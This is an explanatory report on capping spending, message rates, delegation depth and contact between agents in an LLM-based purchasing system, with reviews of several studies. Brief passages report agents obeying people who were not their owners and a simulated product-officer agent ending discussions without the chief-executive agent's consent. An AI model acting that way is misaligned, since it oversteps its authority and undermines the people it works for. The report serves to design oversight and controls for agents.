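The unsynchronised counter exceeded the cap in every trial, and the correctly locked one never did. Khan set the model to give nearly identical output on each run, so the thirty trials are weaker evidence than they appear, and Khan treats the result as a demonstration of the mechanism. The result also depended on the size of the cap, since even the unsynchronised counter would have stayed within a cap of 69 or more.

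The table also shows that the safer methods can refuse calls that would have fitted under the cap. Two calls cost 46 together, less than the cap of 60, but the locked counter admitted only one because two reservations of 31 come to 62. If the second sub-agent had waited for the first to settle, 37 would have been left, enough for its reservation. A program that briefly queues refused calls can therefore complete more of them than one that rejects them outright. Under the split budget, no sub-agent could start, because each share was 20 and the estimate was 31.

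Khan's own tool is written in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can reject a program that copies a budget or uses it twice, before anyone can run it. That protects against a programmer who forgets the lock, but it does not make the cap tighter. With a single agent, a four-line counter in Python, a more common language, did just as well.

Khan also compared the tool with five existing controls by running an agent stuck in a retry loop with a two-cent cap. All five controls exceeded the cap in all 30 trials, while the tool never did. Three of them count steps or turns, which limits the number of calls but not their price. The other two count money, but only after each call returns, so they allow one call too many. That flaw is usually less serious than the tiny cap makes it look, since one extra ten-cent call would exceed a $6 budget by less than 2%.

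Khan's 160 runs in which the model's output could vary are better evidence that reservation works. No run exceeded its cap, and the software never refused a call that it should have admitted. However, a true failure rate of nearly 2% could still produce zero failures in 160 runs.

Khan puts the default estimate at four to six times the actual cost, but the full figures are more spread out, with an average of 6.20 times and a median of 2.51 over 5,190 calls. Most calls therefore reserved two or three times what they needed, and a minority reserved far more. Nobody pays for a reservation that the ledger later cancels, but it blocks other work in the meantime. In a live test with a cap of five cents, the software completed 22 of 40 tasks and refused 18, leaving almost a fifth of the money unspent, enough for about five more tasks at the average cost so far. Asking the provider for an exact token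 count before each call brought the estimate close to the actual cost, but added roughly one to two seconds per call.

A shared pool can also distribute money badly. When four sub-agents shared a cap of five cents, they spent only four, but one made eleven calls and another made two. If the sub-agent that made two calls was responsible for reading contract terms, the department would have researched the price well without reading the contract.

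Reservation depends on knowing the highest possible cost of a call, which is unknown for many current models. Reasoning models write out hidden working before they answer, and providers bill for it as output. According to Khan, the caller's limit on reply length does not bound this hidden text, which can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer. At $20 per million output tokens, a 500-token reply costs one cent, and hidden text 50 times as long adds 50 cents. Reservation therefore can't guarantee that spending stays under the cap. Khan recommends using the provider's controls on reasoning length as the main limit, with reservation as a second layer.

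The method also relies on the provider reporting usage correctly. Khan cites four bug reports of missing or wrong usage data and simulates the consequences. When the provider reported half the true usage, 666 of 1,000 simulated sessions exceeded their cap, and the average overshoot across the sessions was 13.9%. When it reported a fifth, all of them exceeded their cap, and the average overshoot was about 138%. Comparing the ledger with the actual bill after every third call cut the latter overshoot to 22.9%. Billing data often arrives too late for such frequent checks, but even a daily comparison would reveal a recurring error.

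### What happens at the limit

Suppose a run has spent $5.70 of its $6.00 cap when the negotiator is one message away from an agreed price. Stopping it then saves at most 30 cents but may waste $5.70 of work, most of which the department will pay for again when someone restarts the order. It can also leave actions half done, such as an order that the supplier has accepted but the budget agent has not recorded. If a cap often interrupts good work, someone will raise it until it no longer stops anything.

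A soft threshold takes effect before the budget runs out. At about 80% of the budget, Microsoft's TokenOps switches the run to a cheaper model and tells it to answer from the information it already has. If the next call might exceed the remaining budget, the software lowers the limit on the reply's length or stops the run. After stopping a run, it refuses all further calls until a person allows the run to resume. The software makes these decisions using fixed rules, so a model can't decide whether its own run continues.

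In 27 trials with two agent systems, Microsoft found that these rules cut the average cost of a run from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents. The number of runs that finished successfully within the cap rose from 18 to 26. The developers ran the trials themselves and compared the rules with having no controls. The rules do not assess whether an answer is correct, and a run that must answer early will cost less. For the laptop order, the agent should label such an answer as incomplete, so that nobody mistakes two quotations for a full survey of the market.

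Saving state reduces the work lost when a run stops. After each completed step, the software stores the quotations received, the messages sent, the orders placed and the amount spent. A resumed run can then start from a short summary instead of repeating the work or rereading the whole conversation. Saved state can't undo anything outside the system, as Zhang acknowledges, so an order already sent to a supplier remains in place. The remaining budget must not return to its earlier value, or each restart would make money already spent available again.

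The department can also let an agent request more money during a run. Anthropic has a similar process for people on some business plans, where staff who reach their limit can send a request to an administrator, who sees these requests in a queue. An agent's request should state what the run has spent, what it has produced and how much more it is likely to need. Approval should raise the cap by a fixed sum, such as $2, rather than remove it, so that the rest of the run is still capped. At night the run has to wait for approval, which is a problem if a quotation expires at midnight. If people approve nearly every request, the cap is probably too low, and they will soon stop reading the requests.

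The department must also decide what happens when the ledger fails. Anthropic's gateway for its coding tool lets a call through by default if the spending database does not respond within two seconds, according to *Claude apps gateway spend limits*. Administrators can set it to refuse such calls instead. The default suits developers at a keyboard, who spend slowly and can keep working through a short fault. Refusal is better for agents that run unattended, because one could get stuck in a loop and keep spending while the cap is not working.

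### Planning a run to fit its budget

Software can also choose cheaper agents before the run begins. *BAMAS* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) takes a task and a budget, then selects which models to use and how they should work together. It estimates the cost of one call to each model from the model's prices and the expected number of tokens, and looks for the best combination of at least two agents that the budget allows.

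"Best" here means that one stronger model always outweighs any number of weaker ones that the same budget could buy. The study uses two models, DeepSeek-V3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 nano. A call with 500 input and 500 output tokens costs 68.5 thousandths of a cent with DeepSeek-V3 and 25 with GPT-4.1 nano. With a budget of 100 thousandths of a cent, the department could buy four calls to GPT-4.1 nano. GPT-4.1 nano has a weight of 1, so DeepSeek-V3 gets a weight of 1 + 4 = 5. One call to each costs 93.5 and has a combined weight of 6, while four calls to GPT-4.1 nano have a combined weight of 4, so the system picks one of each.

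It then chooses among four arrangements: agents that work in sequence, agents that work in parallel, a critic that reviews drafts, or a planner that directs the others. Yang and colleagues used past runs to train it to make this choice, rewarding correct answers and heavily penalising runs that exceeded the budget. They report accuracy comparable to that of three established systems, at up to 86% lower cost, on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of programming tasks. When budgets were tight, the system tended to choose simpler arrangements.

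The 86% is the best case, and the tasks were short problems with known answers. The method also assumes 500 input tokens per call, but agents in a long negotiation may reread many thousands. The department would still need a cap that blocks calls, because a penalty during training only discourages overspending.

### A second cap at the provider

A provider's cap covers calls that never reach the department's gateway, such as those from a forgotten test program that still has an account key. The department should give its agents their own project or workspace, so that reaching the limit does not cut off the company's customer service. With normal spending of about $80 a day, or roughly $1,800 a month, a monthly limit of $3,000 leaves room for busy weeks and should rarely take effect.

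At OpenAI, a project's hard limit and the organisation's can both apply to the same call. Enforcement takes a moment to take effect across OpenAI's systems, so spending can end slightly above the limit. Calls resume when someone raises or removes the limit, or when the next monthly cycle starts.

According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company also caps monthly spending at $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for its three standard customer tiers, but sets no monthly cap for customers with individually negotiated terms. Organisations can set lower limits for themselves and for their workspaces. A spending limit on the default workspace may miss some usage, including sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts. The organisation-wide limit does cover these sessions, so a customer that runs hosted agents in the default workspace should set both limits.

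The agents' software has to recognise these refusals. OpenAI reports a spending limit with error 429, the code web services commonly use to tell a caller to slow down. Anthropic uses 429 for its own tier caps and 400 for most limits that customers set. A program that treats every 429 as brief congestion may keep retrying until the month ends. The program should check the more specific code inside the error and, if it indicates a spending limit, stop the run and notify its owner.

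### Limits for employees and limits for agents

Companies have begun to limit what each employee may spend on AI tools. Uber reportedly allows each employee $1,500 a month for each coding tool. According to one report, an unnamed firm without limits spent $500 million in a single month. Nobody can check that figure without a name or an invoice, so it is a poor basis for setting a budget. It is 2,500 times Anthropic's highest standard monthly cap, so an Anthropic customer could have spent that much only under individually negotiated terms.

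A limit per employee only loosely caps total spending. At $1,500 per tool each month, 1,000 employees could spend $1.5 million on one tool, and an employee with three tools could spend $4,500. Similarly, a $500 group limit in Anthropic's gateway gives each member $500 rather than creating a shared pool. The gateway also allows daily or weekly limits, which stop one night of overspending from using up the month's budget.

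The gateway adds up costs after each response, so calls already in progress can take a developer past the limit. If one person's 200 sub-agents each have a 50-cent call in progress, the overshoot could approach $100. Anthropic warns developers when they pass 75% and 95% of their limit, but this helps only if they are at their desks to see the warnings.

A limit per employee also does not separate useful work from a faulty run. If a developer's agent loops overnight, it can spend the whole $1,500 and leave the developer without the tool for the rest of the month. The limit suits the twelve purchasing agents even less, because they work for everyone and have no allowance of their own. Charging their spending to the engineer who set them up would either block the department's orders or lead to an exemption for that engineer, which would leave the agents with no limit. The purchasing agents need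 a cap on each run and a daily cap for the department.

Ramp, which sells software for managing company spending, has reportedly restricted agent loops that run unattended. This limits the agents' behaviour directly, regardless of how much of their owner's allowance is left. A developer who sees an agent repeating itself can stop it after it has spent a few dollars, but an agent left unattended at six in the evening could keep spending for fourteen hours before anyone checks.

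## Limiting messages, turns, sub-agents and running time

A spending cap stops a run only after the money is spent. Limits on activity can stop it sooner because they restrict the behaviour that causes the spending: how fast agents send messages, how long they keep answering each other, how many sub-agents they start and how long they run.

### How a token bucket works

A token bucket is a common kind of rate limit. Its "tokens" are permits to send a message and have nothing to do with the tokens by which providers bill. Suppose the gateway gives one of the department's negotiators a bucket with room for 20 permits and refills it at 10 a minute:

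1. The bucket starts full, with 20 permits.
2. Each message the negotiator sends uses one permit.
3. The gateway adds a permit every six seconds, unless the bucket already holds 20.
4. When the bucket is empty, the gateway refuses the next message or holds it until a permit arrives.

The negotiator can send 20 messages at once, for example to ask 20 suppliers for a price, but it can sustain only 10 a minute. With a burst of b messages and a refill of r a minute, at most b + r·t messages pass in t minutes. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the limit for the first day is 20 + 10 × 1,440 = 14,420 messages. At five cents each, they cost at most $721, and each further day adds at most $720.

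A rate limit therefore slows a loop but does not cap the total. An agent that sent one message a second would spend $90 in half an hour without a limit and $16 with the bucket. The delay helps only if someone notices the loop. A slow loop may never reach the limit. The $47,000 loop, if it happened as reported, needed only about one long reply every 16 seconds, so a limit of 10 messages a minute would not have blocked any of them.

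At a given message rate, a limit on running time also limits how many messages an agent can send and how much they cost. If the negotiator may run for only an hour, it can send at most 620 messages, which cost $31.

### One limit for each kind of failure

| Limit | Failure it stops | What still gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per exchange | Two agents that keep answering each other | A new exchange on the same question |
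| Repeated identical requests | Retries of a permanent fault | The same request in different words |
| Delegation depth | Sub-agents that start sub-agents of their own | A wide tree with few levels |
| Simultaneous sub-agents | A wide tree | Short-lived sub-agents started one after another |
| Message size | Long documents that recipients reread every turn | The same document in several parts |
| Lifetime | Slow loops and forgotten agents | A fast burst within the allowed time |

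**Turns.** The gateway should count messages by run and by pair of agents, because agents can reset a per-conversation count by opening a new conversation. With 500-token messages and the prices used earlier, an exchange of 20 messages costs about 58 cents, and one of 200 costs $41.80. When an exchange reaches the limit, the software can pass the best answer so far to the orchestrator or refer the open question to a person.

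**Repeated requests.** The gateway can reduce each request to a short fingerprint of its recipient, action and main details, and refuse the fourth request with the same fingerprint in a run. A fingerprint of the full text would miss many repeats, because a model often rewords a request that has failed. In Mandiant's ledger case, a limit of three attempts per record would probably have stopped the agent within seconds. An agent that checks whether a supplier has replied needs a higher limit, because it has a legitimate reason to send the same request each time.

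**Depth.** The orchestrator is at level 0, and the gateway gives each sub-agent a level one higher than that of the agent that started it. If the limit is 2, an agent at level 2 can't start another. In the earlier example with five sub-agents each, this limit would allow 31 agents instead of 156.

**Simultaneous sub-agents.** Even 31 agents may be too many to run at once, but a cap on simultaneous agents can halt a run. If the cap is ten and all ten agents are waiting for sub-agents that can't start until a place is free, none of them can finish. This is called a deadlock. The gateway avoids it by refusing extra sub-agents instead of queuing them, so the agents that requested them have to do the work themselves. A second counter should limit the total number of sub-agents a run starts.

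**Message size.** A 45,000-token document costs 18 cents each time an agent rereads it at full price. The gateway should return an oversized message to its sender and state the limit. Truncating it is riskier, because a contract summary without its last paragraph may lack the cancellation terms.

**Lifetime.** A program outside the agent has to track the agent's running time. It should measure active time separately from waiting time, since a three-week negotiation may involve less than an hour of work. Each sub-agent needs its own expiry time because it can outlast the agent that started it.

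### What agents lose when messages are cut

Limits on size and turns can also remove information that the recipient needs. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) tested this by dividing evidence between agents and limiting delivered messages to 64, 256 or 1,024 tokens. The software withheld any message that exceeded the limit. The cases were synthetic, so the correct answer was always known. The main results come from the two smaller limits.

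In one task, an agent knew an error code, and another held a manual with 16 or 64 yes-or-no service decisions. When the manual's holder had to send entries without knowing the code, its 64-token message often omitted the relevant one, and the final agent answered 74 of 100 cases correctly. When the first agent sent the code before the other replied, the final agent answered all 100 correctly within the same budget. This held for both sizes of Qwen, the family of models used in most of the tests. A rule allowing only one message per exchange would have prevented the first agent from sending the code before the other replied.

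A more compact format also worked when the whole 64-entry manual was written in a dense code that fitted into 64 tokens. The final agent answered all 50 sampled cases correctly. But complete information didn't guarantee a correct answer. A manual of 1,024 entries fitted into 256 tokens, yet the larger Qwen model answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly until its reasoning allowance rose from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. At $20 per million output tokens, the extra allowance could cost up to 57 cents per answer. Sending the code first gave 25 correct answers out of 25 with the smaller allowance and only 64 delivered tokens.

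In another task, two agents had to decide whether a product met an order's requirements. When each agent reported only the probability of a match, the combined forecast was right in 44 of 60 cases. When a fixed rule forwarded the specifications themselves, the result was right in all 60. A purchasing agent that reports a laptop as "probably suitable" saves a few tokens but leaves out the memory size and charger type, which the next agent needs.

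These tasks were much tidier than a negotiation, and an agent that is allowed to ask a question may not ask it. A third model, Gemma, left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges. It gave 35 correct answers with the question-first method, compared with 37 with a single message.

### Choosing values from normal traffic

The department can use a month of records to set its limits, as it did for its spending cap. The figures below are invented, but at five cents a message they match the costs in the earlier example.

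| Measure for one order | Median | 99th percentile | Largest useful value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages in total | 12 | 60 | 84 | 120 |
| Turns in one exchange | 4 | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| Delegation levels | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Simultaneous sub-agents | 3 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Tokens in the longest message | 400 | 1,500 | 2,100 | 3,000 |
| Active running time | 6 minutes | 25 minutes | 42 minutes | 60 minutes |

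Each limit except depth is about 40% above the largest value in a run that produced something useful. The depth limit has no margin because one more level could multiply the number of agents by five. Orders that need a third level are rare enough for a person to approve. At five cents each, 120 messages reach the run's $6.00 spending cap, so the message limit matters mainly when messages cost less than usual, as when two agents exchange short pleasantries on a small model.

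Each limit, if set at the 99th percentile, would stop about one order a day, as with the spending cap, so the six together could stop up to six. The number would be lower, because a long run tends to exceed several limits at once. For the first two weeks, the gateway can record what it would have refused without refusing anything. The department can then check whether those orders were useful.

Rate limits also depend on when work arrives. The average order needs 16 messages, so 100 orders over an eight-hour day produce about 3.3 messages a minute. A shared bucket that refills at 10 a minute can handle that average, but it delays bursts. If 15 orders arrive in the first ten minutes of Monday morning, they need 240 messages. Only 120 can pass in that time, and the rest take another 12 minutes. Separate buckets for each order remove that delay, but 15 orders can then send 150 messages a minute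 together, and the model provider may start to refuse calls.

### Refused calls and waves of retries

If a provider refuses calls from ten agents within the same second, and each agent waits exactly a minute before retrying, all ten will call again at once and the provider will refuse most of them again. Programmers call this a thundering herd. The pattern can repeat for as long as the agents keep the same waiting time, even though the provider could have handled their calls one after another.

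The usual remedy is to wait longer after each failure and add a random delay, a method called exponential backoff with jitter. HiveMind, a program that sits between agents and a model provider, uses this rule, according to Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *HIVEMIND*:

delay = min(maximum, base × 2ᵏ + a random time between 0 and base).

Here k is the number of the attempt. With a base of one second, the delay at k = 3 is between eight and nine seconds, so ten agents refused at the same time would all retry within one second of each other. Once the delay reaches its maximum, the random part disappears. Drawing the whole delay at random from zero to eight seconds would spread the calls better. HiveMind compensates by sending all retries through a single queue, so they can't reach the provider at the same time.

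HiveMind also adjusts how many calls may run at once. While the average response time stays within a target, it raises the limit by half a call at each update. When responses slow down or the provider returns an error, it halves the limit. A limit of four calls drops to two after an error and takes four increases to recover. Internet traffic control has used the same approach since the 1980s, because cutting traffic quickly and raising it slowly keeps many independent senders from overloading a shared line.

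If errors continue, a circuit breaker stops all traffic. Once HiveMind's breaker has counted 20 calls, it opens if at least half of the calls fail. It blocks every call for ten seconds, then lets one test call through. If the test succeeds, normal traffic resumes. If it fails, the breaker blocks calls for another ten seconds.

A breaker that keeps making test calls can be expensive when the fault is permanent. In the ledger case, a breaker on tool errors could have stopped the first rush after 20 calls, or about $67 at $3.33 a call. One test call every ten seconds would still have cost about $1,200 an hour, so after a few failed tests the breaker should stay open until a person closes it. A breaker that counts errors also won't stop two agents whose messages all succeed, so it can't replace a limit on turns.

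### What HiveMind's tests found

HiveMind grew out of a failure on 15 April 2026. Agyemang and colleagues were running eleven copies of Claude Code on one account when three of them stopped after connection errors. Each of the three had used about 45,000 tokens, and their work was lost. Agyemang and colleagues argue that starting the agents five seconds apart would have kept all eleven running, but they report no test of this. All the traffic also passed through one network proxy, so the provider may not have been the bottleneck.

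Their main tests used a simulated provider that limited requests per minute and, in some cases, returned random errors. Simulated agents made a fixed series of calls and stopped at the first error they couldn't recover from.

| Agents | Requests allowed per minute | Random errors | Agents that failed without HiveMind | Agents that failed with HiveMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | None | 0% | 0% |
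| 10 | 50 | None | 100% | 10% |
| 20 | 50 | None | 100% | 10% |
| 50 | 50 | None | 100% | 0% |
| 11 | 60 | 13% | 73% | 18% |
| 20 | 20 | 15% | 100% | 10% |
| 10, with sudden delays | 60 | None | 100% | 0% |

The improvement is large, but the baseline is weak because an agent that stops at its first refused request will almost always fail under a tight rate limit. Agyemang and colleagues call having each agent retry on its own the natural first response and argue that it causes a thundering herd, but they did not test agents that do this. The results therefore show that coordinated retries are far better than none, but not how much of the improvement comes from the coordination.

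Agyemang and colleagues also switched off one part at a time, and the results support that reading. In the scenario with eleven agents, 64% failed without retries, one agent failed without the adaptive limit, and none failed without the queue for simultaneous calls or without the rate limit. The single failure without the adaptive limit means little, because the complete system had no failures in this test but two in the main test of the same scenario. When the queue was the only part switched on, nine of the eleven agents failed.

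HiveMind took longer overall because it spread calls over time instead of letting agents fail early. On two real model servers running locally, no agent failed with or without it, and it added less than three milliseconds per request. Those servers already queue calls, so these runs didn't test the failure that HiveMind is meant to prevent. A trial against a commercial provider's real limits would be more informative.

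### Which platforms enforce limits

An agent platform may lack any of these controls. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, lets one agent call another but has no built-in limit on delegation depth, no circuit breaker and no cutoff for cumulative spending, according to *Control 2.17*, a third-party guide for financial firms last checked in February 2026. Customers have to build these controls in their own workflows or code. The platform limits each agent to 128 tools, but an agent can still call any one of them endlessly.

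The guide recommends no delegation for personal agents, at most two levels for a team's agents and three for customer-facing ones. It gives three consecutive failures as an example of when a circuit breaker should trip. No experiment supports these rules of thumb. Because the guide isn't Microsoft's own documentation and the product changes, a customer should test the claim by building a harmless chain of four agents and checking whether the platform stops the last call, which takes only minutes.

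Agyemang and colleagues rated five agent tools on how they manage shared access to a provider. They credited LangChain and Microsoft's Semantic Kernel with partial rate limiting and CrewAI with partial control of priorities, but gave Claude Code and AutoGen no credit in any category. They were comparing these tools with their own, and their categories leave out turns, depth and lifetime. Some tools do limit turns, since three of the existing controls in Khan's budget tests counted steps or turns. A buyer should ask about each limit separately, and whether it applies to the whole run or restarts with each sub-agent.

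### Message budgets that the other side can check

A counter at the gateway is enough within one organisation, but two organisations have little reason to trust each other's counters. In *MAGIQ*, Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues (2026) propose a system that lets each agent verify that the other stays within its message budget. An agent's owner decides whom it may contact, how many sessions it may take part in, how many messages it may send per session and how long it may stay active.

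The message count relies on a hash function, which turns any input into a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse. Suppose the department allows its negotiator 12 messages in a session with a supplier's agent:

1. The negotiator's software starts with a secret value and applies the hash function 12 times, keeping each result.
2. The department signs the final result together with the number 12, and the supplier's agent receives both.
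3. With its first message, the negotiator reveals the eleventh result. The supplier's agent applies the function once and checks that it gets the signed value.
4. Each later message reveals the value before the last one. The twelfth message reveals the original secret, and no valid value is left for a thirteenth.

The chain belongs to one session and one recipient, so the negotiator can't reuse it elsewhere. If the supplier allows its own agent only eight messages, the smaller budget applies to the session. An orchestrator can also divide a total among several sessions, and its owner needs to sign only once for all of them.

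MAGIQ's guarantees require at least one honest agent in each session. If both agents are compromised, they can ignore the budget. The time limit also needs a trustworthy clock, and a central service has to check the contact lists. Organisations that share rules under federated governance could meet these conditions more easily than strangers on the internet.

The evidence that the limits hold is a mathematical proof, and the experiments measured only speed. MAGIQ added 0.176 seconds to each task. Avizheh and colleagues put this at less than 0.8% of the time the models needed, but by their own measurements it was about 1% for an email task that took 17.8 seconds. Each user or agent must also be registered once, which takes about 36 seconds. MAGIQ counts messages regardless of their cost or content, so a supplier's agent limited to 12 messages can still send 12 long documents.

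### Evidence from stock exchanges

Stock exchanges have limited messages between automated programs for years. High-frequency traders use software that places and cancels orders within fractions of a second, and most of these orders never lead to a trade. In 2012, the exchanges in Milan and Oslo began charging members whose orders far outnumbered their trades.

From April 2012, the Milan stock exchange charged firms between 1 and 2.5 cents for each order above 100 per trade, calculated daily and capped at €1,000 per firm per day. In *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*, Friederich and Payne (2015) compared 51 Italian stocks with 51 similar stocks from other European countries, two months before and after the change. The volume on offer fell by about 20% at the best prices and by about 30% across the five best price levels. A trade moved the price about 45% more than before. The gap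 between buying and selling prices did not change significantly.

The fee sharply reduced the messages it targeted. The average ratio fell from between 30 and 200 orders per trade to 10 or fewer, according to a study by the Italian regulator that Friederich and Payne cite. Only seven of roughly 90 firms had averaged more than 100. Because the fee was small, Friederich and Payne suspect that these firms feared tougher rules. They think the market became thinner because many fast traders had been making standing offers to buy and sell, which others relied on and which need constant updating.

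Oslo's fee, in force from September 2012, was more selective. It charged 0.05 Norwegian kroner for each order above 70 per trade, calculated monthly. It exempted orders left unchanged for more than a second and changes that improved the price or volume on offer. In *Throttling hyperactive robots*, Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2018) compared stocks with many orders per trade to stocks with few and found no significant change in how easily people could trade.

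It is less clear that Oslo's fee reduced messages. Where a member had sent more than 50 orders per trade in a stock in May, its ratio of orders to trades in that stock was on average 36% lower in September. Where the ratio had been below 50, it rose by 54% on average. Extreme values tend to move back towards the average without any fee, so part of the 36% fall may be due to chance. In the comparison between groups of stocks, the fall in the ratio was not statistically significant.

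Jørgensen and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to Oslo's exemptions for useful orders, but evidence from India complicates that explanation. In *When is the order-to-trade ratio fee effective?*, Aggarwal, Panchapagesan and Thomas (2022) studied two versions of such a fee. They found that it reduced the ratio and improved the market when it applied to all orders, but had little effect when it covered only some. Whether a message limit does harm seems to depend on who sends the excess messages and why, which can't be determined from a count.

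The comparison with language model agents holds only in part. In both cases, programs send messages that take the sender little effort but burden others. But the exchanges charged a fee, whereas a gateway refuses the message. Trading firms also had money at stake and engineers who could rewrite their software, while a purchasing agent that reaches a limit may just try again. A department that buys laptops also has no direct equivalent of a thinner market. The need to check results as well as traffic does carry over, because Milan's fee looked like a success to anyone who counted only orders.

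The department could also monitor the ratio itself. Its agents normally send 16 messages per completed order. If that average rises to 50 for several days, something is probably wrong, even if no single order has come near its limit of 120.

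## Deciding which agents may communicate, and in what form

A limit of 120 messages per order applies equally to every message, whether the stock agent is reporting a count or a negotiator is telling the ordering agent to buy. The department also has to decide which agents may contact one another, on whose authority they act, and what a message must contain.

### The map of permitted contacts

If all twelve agents may contact each other, there are 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 possible pairs, compared with 11 if every message has to go through the orchestrator. A thirteenth agent would add twelve pairs to the open arrangement but only one to the centralised one.

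Direct contact is quick and preserves the sender's wording. When a negotiator asks the contract agent whether a warranty clause is acceptable, the question and answer take two messages. They take four if they go through the orchestrator, which may paraphrase both. Direct contact also lets the other agents carry on if one stops.

Routing through the orchestrator gives the department one place to check, record and halt messages. A faulty agent can reach only one other agent directly, instead of eleven. The orchestrator also has access to the whole order, so it can detect when two agents are doing the same work.

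However, the orchestrator can become a bottleneck. If it needs ten seconds to handle a message and all eleven agents report at once, the last one waits 110 seconds for its message to be handled. The orchestrator's history fills up too. Four reports of 500 tokens from each agent come to 22,000 tokens, which cost 8.8 cents every time the orchestrator rereads them at $4 per million tokens.

The orchestrator is also a single point of failure. If it crashes, every order stops. If it misreads forty laptops as fourteen, it passes the error to every agent it instructs, and none of them has another source to check it against.

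The gateway can reduce both problems by carrying messages directly between approved pairs of agents and recording them, so the orchestrator doesn't have to read each one. The department still has one point of control, but the gateway is ordinary software and can run in two copies in case one fails.

### How the arrangement affects errors, cost and success

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four ways of connecting several agents. The comparison used nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six sets of tasks ranging from financial analysis to software repair. The tools and prompts stayed the same throughout.

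| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Turns per task | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Separate agents, with their answers joined at the end | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| All agents in contact with each other | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| All contact through an orchestrator | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| An orchestrator plus some direct contact | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The error factor greatly overstates how safe the orchestrator was in practice. It estimates, from records of the runs, how much extra work coordination failures caused, and does not count wrong results. Separate agents failed at 63.0% of tasks and a single agent at 53.4%, so the failure rate was 1.18 times as high, not 17.2 times. With an orchestrator, the failure rate was 53.7%, almost the same as for a single agent. After Kim and colleagues accounted for their other measures, the error factor by itself did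 not significantly predict success.

The orchestrator did reduce some kinds of error. Agents overlooked previously established facts at a rate of 8.3% with an orchestrator and 11.2% with open contact, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% in the baseline. The rate of coordination failures, such as conflicting assignments, was 1.8% with an orchestrator and 3.2% with open contact, but 12.4% when agents had both an orchestrator and direct contact. The department should therefore add direct links sparingly.

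Using an orchestrator did not save turns. But these figures come from teams of three, and three agents in open contact form three pairs, the same number as an orchestrator with three workers, so they are not evidence of what the department would save by cutting 66 pairs to 11. Kim and colleagues also fitted a curve to the turn counts, 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724 for n agents. It gives about 212 turns for twelve agents, but the tests included at most nine agents and the curve averages over different arrangements.

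The orchestrator's effect on token efficiency is less clear. The study reports that success per 1,000 tokens fell by about two-thirds with an orchestrator, but also that every arrangement had the same token budget. Success rates were nearly equal, so the arrangements must have used different numbers of tokens, and the budget probably left out some of the traffic between agents.

The type of task mattered more than which agents could contact each other. In financial analysis, a team with an orchestrator completed 63.1% of tasks, compared with 34.9% for a single agent, because agents could study company filings, news and operations separately. In a planning game based on Minecraft, the team completed 28.2% and the single agent 56.8%. For one recipe, a single agent looked up the ingredients, moved them and made the item. The team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to an inventory that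 every agent could already see, so only one agent had necessary work.

The office tasks are the most similar to purchasing, but their results were too close to settle the choice. One agent scored 62.9%, agents with open contact scored 66.4%, and agents with an orchestrator scored 62.1%. The department could reasonably use several agents to research suppliers, but have one agent or an ordinary program complete the final steps of an approved order. The study's most robust finding is that extra agents tend not to help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, so some of the twelve agents may become unnecessary as models improve.

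Later work also gives reasons to keep teams small. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building applications each used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, but total token use kept rising as teams grew. *ToMAS* (2026), reviewing earlier experiments, concludes that simpler systems generally perform better when cost and computing are equal.

Open discussion can also suppress a correct answer. In one case study in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents that criticised each other's forecasts abandoned a correct minority view. In another, agents working in sequence gave a confident forecast without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance. These individual cases do not show how often either problem occurs. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* describes research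 by Zou in which groups sought a compromise even when every agent knew which one was the expert.

A contact map should also specify who decides. The contract agent's answer on contract terms should stand unless a person overrules it, and should not be put to a vote among negotiators. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated software company in which a product-officer agent ended discussions without the chief-executive agent's consent. Giving the chief-executive agent the final say contributed to a 9.4% increase in task success.

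### An identity for each agent

The gateway can enforce a contact map only if it can identify each message's sender. Any agent can write "from the budget agent" in a message, so the department should give each agent its own secret key. The agent's software uses the key to sign messages, and the gateway checks the signature. The key should be kept in that software and never in the prompt, where the model could reveal it.

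Two copies of the same model need different keys, or the records cannot show which one placed an order. A sub-agent needs a temporary identity that names the agent that started it and expires when its task ends.

*Secure multi-agent orchestration*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends signing messages that cross a trust boundary or pass through an intermediary. An encrypted connection protects a message only while it travels, so if the message then waits in a queue, the recipient can't tell from the connection whether someone has changed it. The guidance also warns against putting all agents in a single trusted network, where a problem with one can spread to the rest. It promotes Amazon's own products and reports no experiments, but the point about queues follows from how encrypted connections work.

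People need verified identities too. Shapira and colleagues documented agents obeying people who were not their owners. A signature would help the software tell an owner from a stranger, but it does not show that a message is true, because a negotiating agent deceived by a supplier can still correctly sign a false report.

### An allow-list of senders and recipients

An allow-list turns the contact map into rules that the gateway can enforce. It specifies each sender, its recipients and the types of message it may send, and the gateway blocks all other messages.

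| Sender | May contact directly | Permitted messages |
|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | Orchestrator | Purchase requests |
| Orchestrator | All eleven other agents | Tasks and cancellations |
| Each negotiator | Orchestrator, contract agent, assigned suppliers | Quotations and questions about terms |
| Contract agent | Orchestrator, the three negotiators | Answers about terms |
| Ordering agent | Orchestrator, invoice agent, approved suppliers | Orders and confirmations |
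| Stock, budget, supplier-search and invoice agents | Orchestrator | Results of their own checks |

Inside the department, this list allows 15 pairs. Eleven involve the orchestrator, three connect the contract agent to a negotiator, and one connects the ordering agent to the invoice agent. In that last pair, only the ordering agent can send messages, because the invoice agent has no reason to instruct it.

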